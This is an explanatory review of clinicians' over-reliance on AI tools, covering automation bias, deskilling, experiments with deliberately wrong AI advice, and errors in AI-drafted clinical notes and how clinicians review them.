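# Overdependence on AI in clinical practice: human checks, skills and differences between generations

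## What is overdependence on AI in clinical work, and why do people stop checking?

Overdependence on AI in clinical practice means relying on an AI tool so heavily that its errors reach patients, or that clinicians can no longer do the work properly without it. The concern predates AI, and psychologists first studied it among pilots and industrial plant operators, who monitored automatic systems that worked well nearly all the time. Medicine now has many such systems. In most of them, software produces a finding, a warning or a text, and a person reviews it before anyone acts on it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer, with the clinician as "the final filter". A reviewer can harm a patient by accepting output that is wrong or rejecting output that is right.

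### The tools

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software draws a box around suspicious spots on a medical image or live video, and the clinician decides whether they matter. These tools have the firmest evidence of benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in breast screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two human readings.

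Risk alert software uses the patient's record to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns staff when the estimate passes a threshold. The alert doesn't mark a spot for the nurse to inspect, so the nurse has to go back to the patient to check it. The quality of these alerts varies a good deal. Hundreds of US hospitals used one product, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when outside researchers tested it, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false.

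A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. Clinicians can ask an LLM assistant questions, or the assistant can comment on the record during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated AI Consult, an assistant that comments on the record, at the clinics of the Kenyan provider Penda. Clinicians who had it made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reduction in diagnostic errors was equivalent to avoiding about one for every 18 visits.

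Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Van Zyl (2026) reports in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that reviews of these products found missing content, statements attributed to the wrong person and invented details. None of the products was consistently free of error.

Patient chatbots are LLMs that people consult directly, with no clinician to check the answers before they act on them. According to van Zyl, therapy and companionship were the most common uses of generative AI in 2025, and chatbots have sometimes given harmful information to people with suicidal thoughts.

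### The human checks

A human check is any step at which a person could catch an AI error before it affects a patient. The most common is the clinician's own review, which can use facts that were never entered into the computer. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give the example of an algorithm that classifies a patient as fit to go home for physiotherapy. The patient cannot walk even on level ground, and a nurse who has talked with the family knows that the patient lives up several flights of stairs.

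Other people may check a clinician's work afterwards. In breast screening, a second reader examines the same images. A pharmacist compares a prescription with the patient's other medicines before dispensing it. Supervisors review the work of juniors, and one doctor interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025) described a routine in which an assistant and a senior physician both go over the findings to catch small errors. Patients, who may be the only check on a chatbot, can also object to a note or plan that does not fit what they know of their own history.

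A second check protects a patient only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If two people each miss one error in ten, for unrelated reasons, one error in a hundred gets past both. If the second person doesn't look because they assume the first one did, one error in ten still gets through.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and loss of skill

Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output that a proper check would have caught. For example, a doctor over-relies on an AI scribe by signing a note that records the wrong drug allergy when the patient named the right one minutes earlier. The term does not cover cases where a doctor is misled by an error that nobody could have detected.

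Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right. *Deciding with the machine* (2026), a paper on nursing judgement, describes a ward nurse who, after weeks of false sepsis alerts, receives her third of the night and dismisses it by reflex. She will probably dismiss the next one too, even if it is correct. In *Humans and Automation*, an older human-factors paper on how people work with machines, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse", and they traced much of the disuse to false alarms.

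Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or their own judgement, whereas over-reliance is what happens in a particular case. The trade magazine PSQH, in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, reports a medication error that shows this bias. It involved an automated dispensing cabinet that contained no AI. A patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but the cabinet's screen showed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that the screen disagreed with the medication record, which was correct, but trusted the screen. By the next morning the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

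Her mistake was an error of commission, which here means acting on a wrong AI suggestion. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and some patients then received drugs they did not need. An error of omission is missing something because the AI did not flag it. The nursing paper's example is a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". Omissions are harder to trace afterwards because the record contains no bad recommendation.

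Three further terms describe what can happen to clinicians' skills over years of using AI. Deskilling is losing a skill because a tool now does the work, as when a radiologist grows less able to read scans unaided. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training, as when a trainee has never searched a scan that software had not already marked. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) adds "mis-skilling", which is learning wrong habits from wrong output. Direct evidence of deskilling from AI is limited and comes mainly from colonoscopy.

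### How checking fades

People check a tool less when it is usually right, because they find few errors and are poor at watching for things that seldom happen. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial control rooms, drew on wartime and post-war studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly uneventful source for more than about half an hour. She concluded that people cannot watch for unlikely faults unaided. Making a tool more accurate therefore reduces the number of errors but makes each remaining one harder to catch. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) applies this point to software that warns doctors about drug choices. According to research cited by PSQH, people become less likely to question automation once they perceive it as reliable about 70% of the time, so scrutiny can drop before a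 tool is excellent.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (autumn 2026), people supervised AI agents on tasks outside medicine, some of which contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one good result can be enough to make someone who has just seen a failure less careful.

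In the other experiment, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of clinical AI. They told participants that the software was 96% accurate, but its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then zero. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants said unprompted that it had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. This is good evidence that people can overlook even a gross failure. It is weaker evidence about ordinary practice, where a tool may run well for months before it errs. Experiments cannot easily reproduce those months, so they include far more errors than clinicians would normally meet. The effect of long, nearly faultless use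 remains largely untested with modern clinical AI.

People then shift their attention to where it seems more needed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments from the preceding decades and found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, appears in both experts and novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Clinicians face competing tasks all day. Janhonen and colleagues call the result "learned carelessness", in which skipping a check becomes easier each time a person skips it and nothing goes wrong.

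The evidence from medicine fits this account only in part. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also suggests that people can open the information that would expose an error and still make the error. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in control rooms, where managers required operators to keep a written log to stay alert, and the operators wrote down numbers without taking them in. Eye-tracking studies of people using AI have had mixed results. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (2024), a preliminary study of dentists reading X-rays, found no significant change in how long or how often their eyes rested on a point when AI support was available. A study of ten breast-screening readers, which Sánchez describes, found a change only in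 cases where the AI prompt was wrong. A record that a clinician opened the right page or looked at the right part of an image is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

Checking also takes time. If a tool errs once in 200 outputs and a proper check takes two minutes, a clinician will spend more than six and a half hours checking for each error found. Hospitals often buy these tools to save time, so a full check uses up part of the benefit, and AHRQ notes the irony that clinicians may review less carefully to get the relief the tool was meant to provide. Some outputs take longer to check than others. Sánchez observes that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He offers this as a hypothesis about why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. During a procedure there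 may be no time to check at all, as Greengrass (2026) points out in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. Time pressure appears on most lists of causes, including the one in *MDEF-AI* (2026), but that paper is a risk analysis that maps possible causes to consequences, which is weaker support than an experiment that varied the time available. Doctors themselves find it believable that they would stop checking. One told the interviewers for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore."

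A more basic problem, according to Bainbridge, is that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well. Someone who could not have produced the answer can judge only whether it looks acceptable.

LLMs may make wrong answers look more acceptable than earlier systems did. Those systems gave a light, a number or a short warning, whereas an LLM explains its answer in confident, well-formed prose. Abdulnour and colleagues call this "humanlike fluency", and readers tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Greengrass argues that the explanation is itself output that needs checking. Fluency is the most widely repeated explanation of why LLMs might be riskier than older tools, but also the least tested. Sánchez found no study that had examined it directly, and *Large language models in emergency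 medicine education* (2026) traces the warnings to viewpoint and survey papers. A simple direct test would give clinicians the same wrong advice in hesitant and in confident wording and compare how many follow it.

### Trusting a tool, following it and needing it

Trust in an AI tool is an attitude, following its recommendation is an act, and dependence is an inability to do the work without it, which shows only when the tool is gone. They often occur together, but any one can occur without the others. A clinician with too many patients may follow a recommendation she does not much believe in because overruling it would take longer. Janhonen and colleagues call this outcome "decision substitution", in which a product is sold as support but its recommendation becomes the decision in practice. Another clinician may need a tool badly without over-relying on it, as long as the tool is right and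 available.

In the heart-sound experiment, participants' trust in the software fell only slightly as it went from 90% accurate in the first block to always wrong in the last. The average trust rating fell from 3.40 to 3.03, while participants' accuracy with the software fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to give their own answer before they saw the software's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly. They could still do the task, but they gave up correct answers for wrong ones. Participants' confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the software. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves first. That would fit an older finding, which PSQH takes from a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, among other sources, that users who are confident in their own decisions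 are less prone to automation bias.

The same data also show under-reliance. In the first block, participants averaged 81% but would have scored 90% by copying the software's answers, so they must have overruled some correct advice.

Researchers therefore need cases with known errors to measure how often people follow wrong output, because a questionnaire about trust cannot show this. They have to take the tool away to measure dependence, which neither the questionnaire nor the test cases can show.

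### Age, experience and training cohort

Claims about younger and older clinicians often mix up age, experience and training cohort. Experience is the number of years a person has practised. A training cohort is a group of people who trained in the same period, with the tools then in use. A cohort effect is a difference caused by when people were born or trained, rather than by their current age. A nurse who qualifies at 45 is older than many colleagues but has no experience and belongs to the newest cohort. Familiarity with the tool is a separate factor, since a consultant with thirty years' experience may have first used an LLM last month.

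In most workforces the three are correlated, so they are hard to separate with data from a single date. A 2026 survey that finds less AI use among sixty-year-old doctors cannot show whether doctors use it less as they age or whether this generation uses it less at any age. Following the same people for years helps, although the tools will change in the meantime.

If today's juniors are easy to mislead because they are inexperienced, they will grow out of it, but if the cause is a cohort effect, they will still be easy to mislead in thirty years, when they are the supervisors. Bainbridge raised this second possibility in 1983, when former manual operators were overseeing the new automatic plants. She reported a concern that the plants were living off skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". A hospital whose senior staff learned to read scans unaided relies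 on such skills too. Deskilling would mean that trained staff gradually lost them, and never-skilling would mean that their successors never acquired them.

Few studies can yet show whether overdependence on AI differs between generations of clinicians. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results, but only 11 of their 48 participants were experienced doctors. They recruited between October 2023 and May 2024, so even the students in the study had done most of their training before LLM assistants became common.

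## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

In experiments, when clinicians had the right answer and then saw a wrong one from an AI, they gave up their own answer in between about one in seven and about two in three cases. The rate depends on the task, what accompanies the advice and how the researchers count. Counting every wrong answer clinicians give when the AI is wrong would exaggerate the problem, because some clinicians would have made the same mistake alone. The most informative experiments therefore record each clinician's answer before and after the advice.

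### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. They built an LLM assistant called CORA, which searches medical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then looked at CORA's answer and citations, marked whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

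Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved, eight did the same and one did worse. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question again, since the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the AI.

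An average hides how people treat good and bad advice, so the team also used two narrower measures:

- **Adoption of correct advice** covers only the decisions where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the AI's answer, which was 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- **Resistance to incorrect advice** covers only the decisions where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer, which was 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

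A physician who always copied the AI would score 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, while one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

The two percentages are almost identical, but they come from very different counts. CORA was right about seven times in eight, so physicians had far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They failed to take correct advice 61 times when they needed it, and they gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. The other six right answers they gave up were on questions where CORA was not wrong. Under-reliance therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers as over-reliance, and physicians would have scored about 87% by copying CORA throughout. This does not show that copying is safer in a clinic, because an exam counts every mistake equally, while one missed melanoma can do more harm than treating several rashes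 with a less effective cream.

Other clinicians have been misled much less often, but they have also made much less use of correct advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) applied the same two measures to professionals in a different dermatology task. Their average resistance to incorrect advice was 85.1%, but their adoption of correct advice was only 10.0%. Misleading advice still lowered their accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%. Non-experts in an art task had resistance of 66.6% and adoption of 30.6%, and their accuracy fell further, from 51.2% to 34.0%. A hospital that looked only at resistance would consider the dermatology group safe and miss that its members ignored nearly all the advice that could have corrected them.

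### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Developers often add citations to an LLM's answers so that users can check them. In the CORA study, physicians were much more likely to abandon a right answer for CORA's wrong one when they thought at least one citation supported CORA. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

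The same judgement helped physicians when CORA was right. Those who had started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one in 93 of 121 cases where a citation seemed to support it, compared with 17 of 50 where none did. Relying on citations was sensible overall, because CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported the answer, and 65.8% otherwise.

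The rule fails when a passage is on the right topic but doesn't settle the question. For example, it may cover the right disease and drug but omit the fact that determines which treatment is correct. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable. The physicians misjudged the passages even though they had read them.

This result needs a larger test because it rests on 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower resistance figure runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so the citations may not be what changed physicians' minds. A physician who already doubted her answer might have read the passages more generously and been readier to switch. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these explanations by pairing right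 and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them.

They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge only the text. In a clinic, physicians can see those names, and a respected one might make a wrong answer even more persuasive.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

CORA's errors occurred naturally, but other researchers plant errors so that they can compare the same cases with sound and flawed advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

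Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

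These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because the second group had sound advice on half its cases and looking at ChatGPT's advice was optional. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Flawed AI advice still misled the physicians in this trial after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. To find out, researchers would need to give sound advice to some trained and some untrained physicians, and flawed advice to the rest of both groups.

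### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Unlike the wrong answers shown to physicians in both LLM experiments, an error of omission gives the clinician nothing to question. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied such errors with ten NHS Breast Screening Programme readers who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious regions and scores each one out of 100.

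The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The median share of these cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the missed cancers, readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib, who attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. But the gaze rate fell by only about 6%, while the number of cancers detected fell by almost half, so reduced searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some readers may have seen a suspicious area and let it pass because the software had not marked it.

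However, the readers did not always follow the software. The set also included 14 mammograms without cancer on which the AI had raised a false alarm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI and only 21% without it, possibly because a low score reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the software's highest score was 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something on it when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI.

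Readers may have become more reluctant to recall women for further tests by the second round. This could also explain both results, because they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The AI round always came second, so the study cannot fully rule this out. It also used one company's software and readers with little experience of working with AI.

Taib and colleagues suggest that companies should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. Making the software mark more areas could help, but it slows reading. According to AuntMinnie, median reading time was 25 seconds for a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

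AI support can improve cancer detection overall even if it makes radiologists much worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses, as long as the AI misses few. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a Dutch eye-tracking study of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, found that radiologists were better at telling which mammograms showed cancer when they had AI support. The Swedish screening trial, which compared AI-supported reading with reading by two humans, provides stronger evidence. Sánchez reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would include those missed by both the software and the radiologist, were no more common with AI.

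Showing mammogram readers wrong advice also misleads them. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers shifted 30% of an AI's assessments by one category on the scale of suspicion. Six radiologists then read 200 examinations. Tschabuschnig reports in *Women's Imaging Insider* that the radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases. An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found larger losses in accuracy, which varied with the readers' experience.

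### Wrong advice from a person

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether wrong advice does more harm when people think it comes from a machine. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

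The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy, and wrong advice did similar harm under either label. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better.

Individuals differed widely. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. Of the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. That works out to a wrong diagnosis in about half of the radiologists' cases with wrong advice and about 62% of the other doctors'. These figures don't measure over-reliance, because some participants would have missed a broken rib or a small collapsed lung anyway, and nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice for comparison.

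Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but that did not stop them from following it. The experiment suggests that part of what people call automation bias is a general habit of accepting advice, especially when it comes before a doctor has formed an opinion. A warning that AI makes mistakes would not address that habit. Gaube and colleagues suggest that doctors might receive AI advice only when they ask for it, but the experiment did not test this.

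### Outcomes that contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) examined whether doctors who follow wrong advice notice when patients' results do not support it, using a fictitious disease and drug. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 imaginary patients one after another. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

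The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Yet physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled "high" and only 56% of those labelled "low". That difference would mean about five fewer recoveries among the 30 patients labelled "low".

Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones. They had left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients would do without the drug.

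The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, when the correct rating was zero. They credited the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and had not been told whether the AI had passed any testing. Doctors also learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons explain the early treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes each.

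It is also unclear how much it mattered that the labels came from an AI, because no group received the same labels from a human source. The team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using a version of the task that did not attribute the classification to an AI. As with the X-ray advice, what people said about the AI did not predict their behaviour well. In the first of the new experiments, physicians who thought the AI more reliable were no more influenced by its labels than the others.

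### From experiments to clinics

These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so in ordinary work. One reason is the number of errors that researchers planted in the advice. The table compares five of the experiments with *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial in which pathologists used an AI to help diagnose lung tissue and nobody planted errors.

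| Study | AI advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice group | 3 of 6 cases | Planted |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 mammograms | The software's own, selected for the test |
| Milan mammography study | 30% of assessments | Planted |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 X-rays | Planted |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 1 in 8 answers | The LLM's own |
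| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%) | The AI's own |

The AI in this trial was wrong in 2.3% of readings, so over-reliance on it could cause wrong diagnoses in at most 23 of every 1,000 readings. With the AI's help, pathologists corrected a diagnosis they had got wrong without it in 9.1% of readings, or 91 per 1,000. The possible loss from this tool is therefore well below the gain. The balance would be worse for a tool that erred more often, or one whose few errors concerned the most dangerous diseases.

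The experiments could underestimate over-reliance, because clinicians may accept a rare AI mistake more readily after months of good results. They could also overestimate it, because no patient suffers when a participant clicks the wrong answer. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Most of the LLM evidence also comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used static vignettes or structured tasks, whereas in a consultation the doctor gathers information by asking questions. A doctor with a real patient can also repeat an examination, order a test or ask a colleague. Chanda and colleagues told participants not to consult colleagues or textbooks, which removed some of their usual checks.

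The resistance measure counts only cases where the clinician starts out right, so it can miss harm in cases that are hard even without AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians chose treatments for complex sepsis cases. Without AI advice, they made the best choice in only 47.1% of decisions. The measure would leave out more than half of decisions like these, although wrong advice could still turn a mediocre plan into a dangerous one.

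Some of the most striking results come from very few people or decisions. The NHS study had ten readers and the Milan study had six. The finding that physicians resist wrong advice less when citations appear to support it is based on the 15 occasions when physicians abandoned a right answer.

These studies also used older models. Qazi and colleagues used GPT-4o, and CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, which Chanda and colleagues chose partly because a hospital could run it on its own computers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, used ChatGPT-5.1 but gave planted errors to both groups, so it cannot show how much harm those errors did compared with sound advice.

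One large screening study avoids the problem of planted errors by using data from routine care, and it suggests that radiologists relied too little on AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes results from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which an AI and two radiologists each examined the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. Among the recalled women, 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by only the AI.

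The radiologists may have recalled only the most alarming of the AI's cases, which would explain part of that gap. But among all the women flagged, the AI's group yielded about ten cancers per 1,000 and the radiologist's group about five. The investigators plan to follow up the women who were not recalled, to see whether any had cancers that the AI correctly flagged but the radiologists dismissed in discussion.

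## Do clinicians check AI-written notes, messages and answers?

Clinicians edit most of the notes AI drafts for them, but they can edit a draft without catching its errors. In a simulation, doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Because notes, replies and answers to quick questions are routine, clinicians may review them less cautiously than a proposed diagnosis.

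### From conversation to draft note

An ambient scribe first transcribes the recorded consultation. An LLM then selects what matters clinically and arranges it under headings, and the clinician edits and signs the result. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that the LLM's step takes judgement about what the note can safely omit. The software also works only from speech. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that scribes underrepresent examination findings that a clinician notices but doesn't say aloud.

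At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts it wrote for them, and *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Kind of error | Share of drafts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | No mention of the weight loss and fatigue the patient described |
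| Invention | 11.5% | Advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave |
| Misattribution or accidental inclusion | 9.3% | The spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's |

The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. They thought 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. They may have overlooked other errors, since nobody compared the drafts with recordings.

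*One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. Many of the failures concerned allergies and medicines. Some notes of telephone calls presented the patient's history as the results of a physical examination, which could not have taken place. In one consultation, two of the products recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

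The two studies agree closely on how many notes have something wrong with them, but this is partly luck, because the share of sampled notes that failed ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the auditors applied. The result also depends on whether sentences or notes are counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of sentences in LLM-written notes were invented. If invented sentences were distributed at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one, and a company could truthfully advertise either number.

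Buyers have not always acted on such errors. Ontario approved AI scribes from 20 vendors after evaluators had seen inaccuracies in notes from most of them, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine of the products invented patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed details about mental health. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better. He may be right, but the audit of three scribes, published in August 2026, still found errors in products that clinicians were using.

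Human notes contain errors too, but a Veterans Health Administration study rated them higher than AI scribes' notes. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the study, which compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians on five simulated visits. The clinicians' notes scored higher on every visit. For a patient with back pain, they averaged 43.8 points out of 50, while the scribes' notes averaged 20.3. However, the clinicians wrote from recordings, and their notes might have been worse in a working clinic.

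### What clinicians change before they sign

At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and signed 14.9% of notes unchanged. Editing varied widely between physicians, with one changing 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii in which clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no edits.

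A clinician may read a note and still leave it unedited. The UC Davis physicians had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed, so a careful reader could reasonably have left many of them unchanged.

Heavy editing doesn't prove that someone checked the facts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared real drafts with the final versions and found that clinicians mainly deleted, condensed and reframed text. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians edited most intensively in the assessment and plan, where they record what they think and intend to do. Many of the failures in *One note in three* concerned allergies, the patient's identity or the examination, which often appear elsewhere in a note. Clinicians may therefore be spending much of their editing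 effort on sections where errors are less likely, though no study has compared edits and errors in the same notes.

Comparing drafts with final notes shows what clinicians changed, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that appear in both. To count the errors left in signed notes, researchers would have to compare the notes with recordings. In some places they would have to do this quickly, since the company that supplied the Hawaii scribe deletes its recordings after 30 days.

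In research cited by *For the record*, human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may work less well for ambient scribes. Dictation software tries to write down exactly what the clinician said, so a mistake often produces an odd word. An LLM's draft reads smoothly even when something is missing, which is why Topaz considers omissions harder to spot than inventions.

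### An illustration: one wrong sentence

The following case is invented. A 66-year-old man sees his family doctor about a painful knee and mentions that his wife takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The AI scribe's draft lists warfarin among the patient's own medicines. The doctor rewrites the plan for the knee, overlooks the medicine list and signs the note.

A few weeks later she refers him to a surgeon, and an LLM drafts the letter from his record, including the warfarin. The surgeon copies the medicines from the letter into his own notes. Warfarin now appears in three documents, which seem to confirm each other even though all three entries come from one sentence. The recording needed to check that sentence may no longer exist.

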